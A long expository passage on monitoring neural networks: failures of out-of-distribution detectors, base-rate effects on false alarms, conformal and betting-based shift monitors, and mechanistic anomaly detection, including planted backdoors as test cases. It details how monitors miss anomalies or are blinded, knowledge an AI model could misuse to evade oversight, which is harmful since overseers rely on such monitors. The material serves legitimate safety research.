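Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant activations. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to normal and foreign images together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers among the four networks.

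The improvement did not transfer to other datasets. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse for textures and for the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection. An engineer therefore needs examples of the foreign images to choose the directions.

Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of an anomaly. Some normal photographs show several objects and have several valid labels, so a good classifier should make uncertain predictions on them. Uncertainty scores separated ImageNet-OOD from these photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also make a confident prediction on a foreign image. The scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures. With thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images, the scores missed more than 60% of foreign images on average across 14 networks.

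Li and colleagues found the same with text, using a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same false alarm rate, more than 95% of examples from a different collection, SNLI, passed. The result is harder to interpret because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data. Passing its examples is a failure if the aim is to detect data from another source, but not if the aim is to detect errors and the network answers them correctly.

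### Attempts at repair

An obvious fix is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A related method, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of foreign images. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on images of familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. The method can therefore make the dog easier to detect but the cartoon cat harder to classify correctly.

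Others have proposed measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters, expecting it to be higher for inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues object that more training data reduces this uncertainty for all inputs, including those that remain unlike the training data. In their test with three classes, more normal data made detection worse.

Defenders of existing detectors can argue that an imperfect stand-in is still useful. In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests by Zhang and colleagues, who include two designers of ReAct, the detector ASH scored an AUROC of 95.7% on foreign images that were fairly easy to tell from ImageNet. On harder ones it scored 78.2%, or 82.2% when the classifier had trained on artificially varied images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training makes a network rely less on accidental features and more on those related to the meaning of its labels. Li and colleagues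 accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that training on more classes generally helps, but they deny that this removes the mismatch. Near misses like the dog support their view.

Their objection is weaker if an anomaly is defined as an input that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that assigns similar probabilities to two labels has a good chance of choosing the wrong one, so its uncertainty is directly relevant. Uncertainty still doesn't reveal confident errors, such as a dog classified as a cat with high probability.

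### Definitions in the user's words

If the right definition depends on the user, the user could tell the detector what to look for. Some recent systems for surveillance video accept a description such as "explosion" along with the video and give every frame an anomaly score. If a video contains a shooting and then an explosion, changing the description should change which event gets the high scores. Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, found that it often does not, a failure they call *definition blindness*.

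A blind detector can do well on the usual tests. One of these, Drift@5, varies which events count as anomalies and compares their frames with all other frames. On three standard video collections, 88% to 96% of those other frames show nothing unusual, and only the rest show anomalies that the user did not ask for. The AUROC is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

AUROC = ω × AUROC(normal frames) + (1 − ω) × AUROC(other anomalies)

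where ω is the share of normal frames. On the XD-Violence collection, a system called LaGoVAD had 90.3% on the first comparison and 55.4% on the second, which is close to chance. Since ω was about 0.88, its overall score was still 85.9%. A part of LaGoVAD that never receives the user's definition scored 84.7% by itself.

Song and Lee therefore designed tests in which blindness shows. One leaves out the normal frames and measures how well a detector separates the requested event from other anomalies. Another keeps the frames the same and measures how much better the detector finds an event with the matching definition than with the wrong ones. A completely blind detector gains nothing from the match. These are results for XD-Violence:

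| Detector | Requested event against other anomalies (AUROC) | Gain from the matching definition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 41.0% | −0.1 |
| VadCLIP | 60.8% | 5.0 |
| InternVL3 8B, a general vision–language model | 71.1% | 20.9 |
| DeCoS, Song and Lee's own method | 87.1% | 49.2 |

DeCoS measures how well a frame matches the requested definition and subtracts the frame's average match to a list of competing definitions. This cancels out signs of trouble that all the definitions share, such as people running. DeCoS then multiplies the result by a score from a general anomaly detector that ignores the definition, so it will tend to miss events to which this detector gives a low score. The method needs the list of competitors, so even a definition in words works here by comparison with named alternatives.

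DeCoS did almost as well on XD-Violence (86.3%) when it was given descriptions of the events instead of their names. However, all the descriptions were of events that the datasets already label, and Song and Lee do not claim that the method can follow every definition a user might write.

They also tested whether detectors could pick out the requested event when a video contained several. In clips they assembled from separate events, the matching definition improved InternVL3's AUROC by 36.2 points and DeCoS's by 53.5. In 43 real videos with several kinds of anomaly, a small sample, DeCoS still gained 36.1 points, but InternVL3 did 2.6 points worse with the right definition than with the wrong ones.

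## How rare false alarms must be, and how large a shift must be

A monitor will make mistakes whichever definition of "anomaly" it uses. If the inputs that matter are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Monitors for distribution shift have a related problem, because with enough data a statistical test detects changes too small to matter.

### Ten inputs in a million

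Suppose a network receives a million inputs a day, 10 of which matter, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On an average day, the monitor flags 9.5 of the 10 inputs that matter and about 50,000 of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged input matters is

P(matters | flag) = (0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 999,990) ≈ 0.0002

So about 1 in 5,300 alarms is true. Someone checking one alarm a minute without a break would need 35 days to get through one day's alarms.

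The calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that an input matters by the monitor's informativeness, which here is 95/5, or 19. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to 19 to 100,000. For half of all alarms to be true, the odds would have to reach 1 to 1, which takes an informativeness of about 100,000. Since no detection rate exceeds 100%, the false alarm rate must be near 1 in 100,000. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% hardly helps, since it adds only one true alarm every two days.

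In the first table of invented counts, the monitor flagged 80 of the 100 inputs that mattered and 50 of the 1,000 ordinary ones, so 62% of its alarms were true. That share was so high only because one input in eleven mattered. If 10 in a million mattered, only 0.016% of its alarms would be true at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are true. If the detection rate falls to 70%, 58% are still true. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2% are true, even with perfect detection. Axelsson cites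 research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. The anomaly detectors whose published results he compared had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

He also suspected that one large evaluation had overstated how well the detectors worked. The test included new kinds of attack, but its ordinary traffic was like the training data, so it did not test the detectors on traffic that was unfamiliar but harmless.

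Axelsson concedes that his calculation suits attacks that show up in a single event. Someone using a stolen account may leave traces in many records, in which case the engineer can score whole accounts instead of single events. If the ten inputs that matter all come from one account out of 10,000, the required informativeness falls from 100,000 to 10,000, and the monitor has more evidence for each decision.

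Combining monitors can also help. Suppose an engineer has four monitors with an informativeness of 19 each and acts only on inputs that all four flag. If their errors are independent, the combined informativeness is 19^4, or about 130,000, and the four together still detect 81% of the inputs that matter. In practice, monitors that examine the same input tend to raise false alarms on the same oddities, so the combined informativeness would be lower.

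### Why a high AUROC doesn't settle the matter

The AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. False alarm rates below 1 in 100,000 make up a thousandth of one percent of that range, so the detection rate there has almost no effect on the AUROC.

Suppose a monitor scores 1% of normal inputs above every input that matters, and the other 99% below. Its AUROC is 99%, but it detects nothing until the threshold is low enough to flag that 1%, which produces 10,000 false alarms a day. A second monitor scores half of the inputs that matter above every normal input, and scores the other half at random. Its AUROC is only 75%, but with the right threshold it finds five of the ten inputs that matter every day, with no false alarms.

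More ordinary scores fall in between. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99% means their centres are 3.3 standard deviations apart. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor with these scores detects 16% of the inputs that matter, and about one alarm in seven is true. Axelsson therefore compared detectors at the far left of the ROC curve, and wanted a detection rate of 70% at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

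### Conformal p-values

To choose a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate, an engineer can use *conformal p-values*, which rank each new input among the reference inputs. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the standard formula in an appendix. The engineer first fixes an anomaly score without using the *n* reference inputs, for example by training it on other data, and then computes the score of each reference input. As with the p-values of Dadalto and colleagues, the monitor finds the share of scores at least as high as the new one, but it also counts the new input itself:

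*p* = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ new score) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

Whatever α the engineer chooses, a normal input has *p* at most α with probability no more than α. This is because the new input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Among 1,000 normal inputs, for example, the chance that the newest has one of the five highest scores is 5 in 1,000. Ties can only make *p* larger. The bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it avoids the problem with Gaussian and Laplace tails. Even a random score gives valid p-values, though its detection rate is no higher than its false alarm rate.

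The argument requires the new input and the reference inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee doesn't cover messages from 2024 compared with a reference set from 2023, because these are not exchangeable.

The extra 1 in the formula matters most for extreme inputs. Without it, an input that scored higher than all *n* reference inputs would have a p-value of zero, even though one normal input in *n* + 1 scores that high by chance. The extra 1 keeps every p-value at or above 1/(*n* + 1). A monitor with 999 reference inputs that flags only p-values of 1 in 100,000 or lower will therefore never flag anything. It needs at least 99,999 reference inputs, and with exactly that many, it flags only inputs that score higher than all of them.

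The highest reference score then sets the alarm threshold, which makes the monitor fragile. If 10 in a million inputs are anomalies that matter and nobody has removed them from the reference data, a reference set of 99,999 inputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A single high-scoring anomaly in that set could keep the monitor from flagging any later ones like it.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a version that breaks ties with a random number between 0 and 1. An input that scores higher than all *n* reference inputs gets that random number divided by *n* + 1, so its p-value can be arbitrarily close to 0. This doesn't help detect anomalies. With 999 reference inputs and a limit of 1 in 100,000, the monitor would flag a random 1% of the inputs that score higher than every reference input and miss the rest, however strange they were.

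The guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets the engineer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that p-values computed from one reference set depend on each other, and offer a stricter method whose guarantee holds for the set in use. In the extreme tail, the false alarm rate for one set can be far from the average. With 99,999 reference inputs and the threshold at their highest score, the true rate averages 1 in 100,000 but is more than twice that for about 14% of reference sets. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 reference inputs.

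Bates and colleagues also prove that conformal p-values can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. This is close to what Axelsson wanted to limit. But with the same scores, a monitor can reduce that share only by flagging fewer inputs, and if the scores don't separate the ten inputs from the million, it will usually flag none.

### Whether a stream has changed at all

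Suppose a monitor for distribution shift tests whether the average length of messages has changed, with a false alarm rate of 5% per test, and the engineer knows the old average exactly. The number of inputs needed to detect a shift of *d* standard deviations with a probability of 80% is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, this comes to about 78,000 inputs. If messages average 100 words with a standard deviation of 50, the shift is half a word. A system that receives a million messages a day would collect that many in less than two hours.

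| Inputs tested | Shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 0.028 |
| 78,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0028 |

The size of the shift that sets off an alarm therefore depends on how much data the monitor has, not on whether the shift matters. "The distribution has changed" is too weak a definition for a busy system, because some small change is almost always happening. A lower p-value also doesn't mean a more important shift, since the half-word shift has a p-value of about 10^−23 at a million inputs.

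The same test misses the ten inputs that matter. Even if each were five standard deviations from the average, they would move the average of a million inputs by only a twentieth of its standard error.

In an early study of shift detection in deep learning, Rabanser and colleagues compared tests of this kind. Across the shifts they tried, the best approach was to pass both batches through an already trained classifier, which reduces each image to a few numbers, and then compare those numbers. To judge whether a shift was harmful, they found it useful to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from reference inputs. This classifier also picks out the examples most typical of the shift.

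### Testing for a rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed that a monitor should ignore any shift that leaves the network's performance roughly unchanged. They measure performance by the *risk*, which is the average loss per input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the data must refute before the monitor raises an alarm, is

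*R*_T ≤ *R*_S + ε

where *R*_S is the risk on the reference distribution, *R*_T the risk in use, and ε the increase that the engineer is willing to tolerate. A shift of any size satisfies the null hypothesis if it does little harm.

Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the monitor uses confidence bounds. It computes an upper bound *U* on the reference risk from labelled data that the network has not trained on. After each new labelled input, it updates a lower bound *L* on the current risk, and it raises an alarm when *L* > *U* + ε. Suppose the network got 6% of the held-out data wrong, *U* is 8.5%, and the engineer tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The alarm sounds once *L*, the lower bound on the current error rate, exceeds 13.5%.

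An ordinary confidence bound is reliable only for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance, so it would not work here. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an unchanging stream with a bound that should fail 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as new data arrived, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the allowed error probability among the checks, as in a Bonferroni correction, made the bounds much looser. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. If that probability is 1 − δ for the two kinds of bound together, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

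In one experiment, a small network trained on clean MNIST digits was tested on distorted ones, with an alarm set for a 10% rise in the error rate. Only one distortion, moving the digit sideways or up and down, was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks the mildest. In another experiment, a network labelled each photograph with a set of possible classes that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. With an alarm set for a 5-point drop in that rate, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered it. For a monitor meant to detect any change in the inputs, flagging all of these distortions would have been justified.

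*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) considers a similar test and finds that the expected detection delay varies inversely with the rise in expected loss, so the test detects serious failures sooner than slight ones.

If the distribution keeps drifting, the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas applies to the *running risk*, the average over all inputs since deployment. After a long period of low error, the running risk rises slowly even if the network suddenly fails. Suppose the error rate is 6% on the first million inputs and then jumps to 50%. The running risk rises by 5 percentage points only after another 128,000 inputs. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, though the average time to one is at least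 1/δ steps.

An average also hides rare failures. If the network begins to fail on the ten inputs in a million that matter, its error rate rises by a thousandth of a percentage point. A tolerance of 5 points is 5,000 times larger than that rise. Setting the tolerance to zero would not help much, because detecting such a small rise above an error rate of 6%, with 80% probability and a single test at the 5% level, would take about 3.5 billion labelled inputs, or nearly ten years of traffic. The definition is therefore too strong for a failure that must not happen even once, unless the engineer can assign that failure a much larger loss than ordinary mistakes.

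### Betting against the null hypothesis

Prinster and colleagues build their monitor on conformal p-values, which it combines by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new p-value before seeing it. A bet on low values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.01 raises it by 49% and a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40%. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler gains nothing on average. *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches *c* to at most 1/*c*, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

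This wealth is called a *conformal test martingale*. Each p-value can increase it by at most half, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 12 inputs, and a single bizarre input cannot set off the alarm.

The plain martingale detects departures from exchangeability, whether or not they are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on simulated data with two classes, using a classifier that was optimal when 25% of inputs belonged to the first class. The martingale behaved much the same when that share rose slowly from 10% to 45%, a benign shift, as when it rose from 50% to 85%, a harmful one. When the shift happened before the first input, the martingale did not grow, because the shifted inputs were exchangeable with one another.

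Prinster and colleagues weaken the null hypothesis to allow some shifts. Their example is a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If younger patients start to arrive, the inputs change, but the relation between a patient's data and the risk of sepsis stays the same. The monitor estimates the ratio *g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*) of the new input density to the old one, which is how much more common each kind of patient has become, and weights the reference patients accordingly when it computes p-values. The null hypothesis is that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and that the estimated ratio is correct. A mild change in the patients' ages should leave the weighted p-values evenly spread, but a new strain of microbe that is unusually dangerous to children should not.

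A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when the weighting should begin and helps diagnose alarms. If both martingales grow, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the weighted one grows, the labels have probably changed.

After a harmless shift in medical expenditure data, the prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time. The plain martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not, as intended. With brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted martingale raised an alarm only at the highest level of brightening, when 30% of the images were still clean. For shifts in the relation between inputs and labels, Prinster and colleagues compared the weighted martingale's average delay, measured in inputs, with that of a betting version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Both methods had a 1% limit on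 the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Test for a rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The two monitors don't test the same thing, though. The gambler can also bet on high p-values, so a change that made the predictions *more* accurate would count as evidence against the null hypothesis. The slower test ignores improvements. (The original paper also omitted an assumption from its main theorem, which a later version corrects without changing the experiments.)

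Prinster and colleagues offer a faster version that guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms, which they set to 20,000 inputs in their experiments. It detected the change in medical expenditure after 102 inputs instead of 116. At a million inputs a day, however, that guarantee would permit an average of 50 false alarms daily.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies betting directly to the risk. In one of its experiments, an alarm based simply on the measured running risk took an average of 166 steps but produced false alarms in about 4% of settings, while the betting method took 262 steps and produced none. When the data arrived in batches of 50, both took 75 steps and produced no false alarms.

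### Estimating harm without labels

All these harm-based tests need the correct labels, which may arrive late or never. A bank, for example, waits years to learn whether a borrower repays. Several methods therefore replace the missing labels with an estimate.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They then use labelled data to choose one cut-off for a high true error and another for a high predicted error, so that inputs with a high predicted error usually have a high true error too. The monitor tracks the share of inputs with a high predicted error. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this share exceeds the share of high true errors in the labelled data plus a tolerance and an allowance for uncertainty. The null hypothesis is that the share of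 high errors has not risen by more than the tolerance.

The second model only has to rank inputs roughly by error, so its predictions don't have to be accurate. In tests on four collections of tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still found between 40% and 90% of the high-error inputs after a shift. Usually, no more than a quarter of the inputs it selected were mistakes. The limit on false alarms holds only if inputs with a low true error but a high predicted error do not become more common in use. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption, but an engineer without labels cannot check it on a new stream.

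*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement instead. Its method, D3M, trains the network with a last layer that represents many slightly different classifiers, all consistent with the training data. For a batch of inputs, the monitor samples labels from several of these classifiers and records the highest rate at which any one of them disagrees with the network's own answers. It does the same for many batches of reference data, and raises an alarm if the new batch's rate is in the top α of the reference rates. The idea is that classifiers that agree on familiar inputs will disagree on inputs where the training data doesn't determine the answer.

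Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M raises few false alarms under harmless shifts, and prove that it separates harmful from harmless shifts under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels. When nothing has changed, each check has a false alarm probability of about α. With α at 5% and a check every hour, the operator would get at least one false alarm on most days.

A compromise is to label a few inputs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label the rest and use the few true labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

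risk ≈ average loss on unlabelled inputs, using the model's labels + average of (true loss − loss using the model's labels) on labelled inputs

Suppose the model's labels imply an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs they imply 9%, but the true rate is 14%, so the estimate adds the missing 5 percentage points to the 10% and gives 15%. This estimate is right on average however bad the model's labels are, and good labels make it less noisy. The null hypothesis and the alarm rule are the ones Podkopaev and Ramdas use for the running risk, so the limit on false alarms again needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

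Zhang, Cai and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per time step. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. They also tested a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The alarm came sooner with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model. These gains are modest, and most of the experiments permitted a generous 25% chance of a false alarm.

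Some true labels are necessary, because the right answers can change without any change in the inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this with TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions from tables. When the relation between inputs and labels changed but the inputs stayed the same, accuracy fell sharply, yet an input-based detector did no better than with no shift. When only the frequency of each label changed, as happens with diagnoses in flu season, accuracy barely changed, but the detector detected the shift wherever the inputs had changed substantially.

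An error predictor or a set of disagreeing classifiers has the same limitation. If people ask "Who won last month's election?" equally often every year, both methods produce the same numbers before and after the model's answer becomes outdated.

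## Unusual mechanism instead of unusual input

A network can give the same output for different reasons. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD) flags an output if the network produced it by a mechanism it did not use on the reference data, whether or not the input looks unusual. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes his work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a network has computed about the world when its output doesn't show it.

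### A diamond in a vault

In Christiano's example, a vault contains a diamond and several cameras, and a network predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Whenever the diamond stays on camera in the reference data, it has actually stayed in the vault. The network predicts that the diamond will stay on camera roughly because a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way from one frame to the next.

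Now the network receives a situation in which a robber is about to replace the diamond with a fake between two frames. A good network predicts the usual pictures, because the fake looks the same. Neither checking the prediction nor watching the cameras afterwards will reveal the theft. But the network made this prediction by computing that the robber would copy the diamond's appearance, instead of computing, as it usually does, that an undisturbed object would go on looking the same.

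Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If a robber tampers with the cameras, the light in the picture no longer comes from the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom replica doesn't fit the usual explanation. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. He suggests that we could define any action that keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason as not stealing it.

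This assumes that the network's prediction takes the robbery into account. If the network fails to detect the robber and therefore predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, it uses the normal mechanism, and the monitor has nothing to flag.

### How much the normal reasons explain

Christiano states the problem with a function *f* that turns an input into a number. It consists of the network followed by some measurement of its output. In the vault, *f*(*x*) could be 1 if the network predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 if not. On the reference data *D*, the value of *f*(*x*) varies around its mean E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the monitor has to work out how much of the deviation

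*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

Suppose a network values houses at £300,000 on average, and values a new one at £500,000. If floor area and location account for £190,000 of the difference, with the same effects as on the reference data, the valuation is almost entirely normal. If they account for only £20,000, and the rest is due to a code phrase in the advertisement, the valuation is anomalous, even though plenty of ordinary houses are worth £500,000. Security researchers call a planted trigger like the code phrase a *backdoor*. Christiano recommends backdoors as test cases because they give a network two clearly different mechanisms. The test becomes much harder if the defender must choose a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor.

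Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms can occur separately. Suppose a network has learned to add numbers below 1,000, and someone has planted a backdoor in it.

| Input | Compared with the reference data | How the network gets its answer | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 + 455 | ordinary | adds | pass |
| 4,812 + 3,907 | larger numbers than any seen | adds | pass |
| 417 + 286 | ordinary | detects the trigger and returns a stored 703 | flag |

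A monitor that flags numbers outside the usual range classifies the last two the opposite way. The stored answer to 417 + 286 happens to be correct, so even a monitor that checked answers for correctness would not flag it.

The definition is too strong to catch every input that matters. A language model that answers "Who won last month's election?" from old text uses the same mechanism in 2024 as it did in 2023, so MAD doesn't flag the question even though the answer is now wrong.

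### An explanation that stops working

A monitor doesn't need a full account of the network. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), suggest searching for an explanation that works on trusted inputs but not on the new one, and raising an alarm if the search finds one.

Such a partial explanation can be useful in the vault example. Suppose the network predicts the camera image by first computing which of three situations holds: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone but a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it, or the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty stand. An engineer studies the network only on inputs without tampering, some of which include open thefts. She finds the part that is active when the diamond is safe, and sees that on these inputs it alone determines whether the predicted image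 shows a diamond. She never finds out what the part for the screen does.

When a robber puts up a screen, the part she knows about is inactive, so her explanation predicts an empty stand. The network predicts a diamond, and the mismatch sets off the alarm. She only needed to know which part accounts for the output on trusted inputs, not that it represents a safe diamond or anything about screens. A program might be able to find that part without any human understanding.

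A simpler approach is to skip the explanation and look for outliers among the activations. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, objects that this treats every direction in the space of activations as equally important, when some affect the output much more than others. The approach may also miss anomalies that depend on a combination of activations. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and on the reference data their product is always 1. Four combinations satisfy this, and if they are equally common, each activation averages 0 and no two are correlated. A new input with activations 1, 1 and −1 has a product of −1. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is 3, the same as for every reference input, so a detector based on this distance can't distinguish the new input from them.

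Neyman plans to find the features, such as this product, that explain why the network scores well on the reference data. The monitor then predicts the score on *x*\* from those features alone. If the network gets a high score that the features don't account for, something else must have produced it.

### Christiano's algorithm

The reference data may contain some tampering that nobody noticed, and a good explanation of the data would then include tampering among the normal reasons. Christiano's algorithm allows for this. In its simplest form, the diamond appears safe for one of *N* reasons that never apply together, with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_N. The engineer doesn't know which of them are bad, but has prepared the data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones account for no more than a small share ε of the cases. A set *S* of reasons is *plausibly good* if it explains at least 1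 − ε of the behaviour:

sum of *p*_k over *S* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N)

The monitor flags *x*\* if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe on *x*\*.

Suppose that when the diamond appears safe, it is because nobody tried to steal it (probability 0.70), a lock stopped the thief (0.299), or someone tampered with the cameras (0.001). With ε = 0.002, a set has to explain at least 0.998 of the cases.

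| Set of reasons | Share explained | Plausibly good |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, lock, tampering | 1.000 | yes |
| No attempt, lock | 0.999 | yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.701 | no |
| Lock, tampering | 0.300 | no |
| Any single reason | at most 0.700 | no |

Both plausibly good sets include the lock, so the monitor passes an input on which a lock stops the thief. It also passes one on which nobody tries to steal the diamond. If *x*\* involves tampering, the set "no attempt, lock" fails to explain it, and the monitor raises an alarm. Nobody has to specify which of the three reasons is the bad one.

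The result depends on ε. When ε is 0.0005, only the full set is plausibly good, so the monitor does not flag tampering. When ε is 0.3, "no attempt" is plausibly good by itself, and the monitor flags every case where a lock stops a thief.

The rule is simpler when reasons never overlap. The largest set without reason *k* contains every other set without it, and is plausibly good exactly when reason *k* accounts for a share of ε or less. The monitor therefore flags an input if its reason accounts for at most ε of the behaviour on the reference data, or never occurred there. This is the low-probability definition with mechanisms as the groups, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to decide how to divide the groups.

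Christiano gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion, and the diamond stays on camera for a billion equally common reasons, perhaps a billion kinds of object permanence. Each reason is then as rare as tampering is allowed to be, so the monitor flags every input. He regards such false alarms as manageable. One remedy is to make ε smaller, but this works only if the engineer can also make tampering rarer in the reference data. Another remedy, if an AI system chooses the plans that the monitor checks, is to have it choose plans that keep the diamond on camera for about as wide a variety of reasons as in the reference data.

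In a real network, reasons overlap and interact. Christiano therefore proposes measuring how much of the effect on *x*\* each plausibly good part of the explanation captures, and basing the decision on the lowest figure. Xu told Filan about a similar rule, in which the parts kept must explain 99.9% of the variance in the network's behaviour on the reference data. Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and each gives a false reading once in 1,000 times, independently of the other. Both give false readings together once in a million times, so an explanation can assume that this never happens and lose almost no accuracy. But if someone tampers with both, that assumption makes the explanation fail completely. Xu would be suspicious of any input on which dropping a mechanism makes the explanation much less accurate, when dropping it makes almost no difference on average.

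### Reasons as terms of a sum

The algorithm only works if there are limits on what counts as part of an explanation. Christiano says choosing a part should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad.

Dropping a term from a sum removes it for every input. If the monitor drops "nobody tried to steal the diamond" to make *x*\* look unexplained, it also loses 70% of the reference cases, and the remaining set is no longer plausibly good. The monitor therefore can't drop a reason that many other inputs share just to flag one input.

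Given 1,000 reference cases, a classifier that can pick out individual cases could accept all of them and reject *x*\*. It would then explain 100% of the behaviour on the reference data but fail to explain the new input, so the monitor would flag that input. The same trick works for any other input. (ARC's text describes the problem the other way round, as always being able to find a plausibly good reason that *does* explain the input. But the algorithm uses the minimum, so one set that fails to explain the input is enough to flag it.) Similarly, the convex hull test flags almost everything because it can choose a direction after the image has arrived.

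### Counting mechanisms

Xu also suggested a simpler procedure to Filan. The monitor keeps a list of the mechanisms seen on clean data and flags any other mechanism. Someone inspects each flagged mechanism and adds it to the list if it is harmless. If the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, Xu expects a false alarm rate of around 1/*n* after *n* clean samples.

For any one mechanism, the rate is no higher than that, as with a single yes-or-no property of the input. But the monitor raises a false alarm if *any* harmless mechanism appears for the first time, so the small probabilities for all the mechanisms add up.

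Suppose each input uses one of *m* equally likely mechanisms. The probability that the next input uses a new one is (1 − 1/*m*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*n*/*m*). After a million samples, we get:

| Number of mechanisms | Next input uses a new one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | less than 1 in 10^434 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% |

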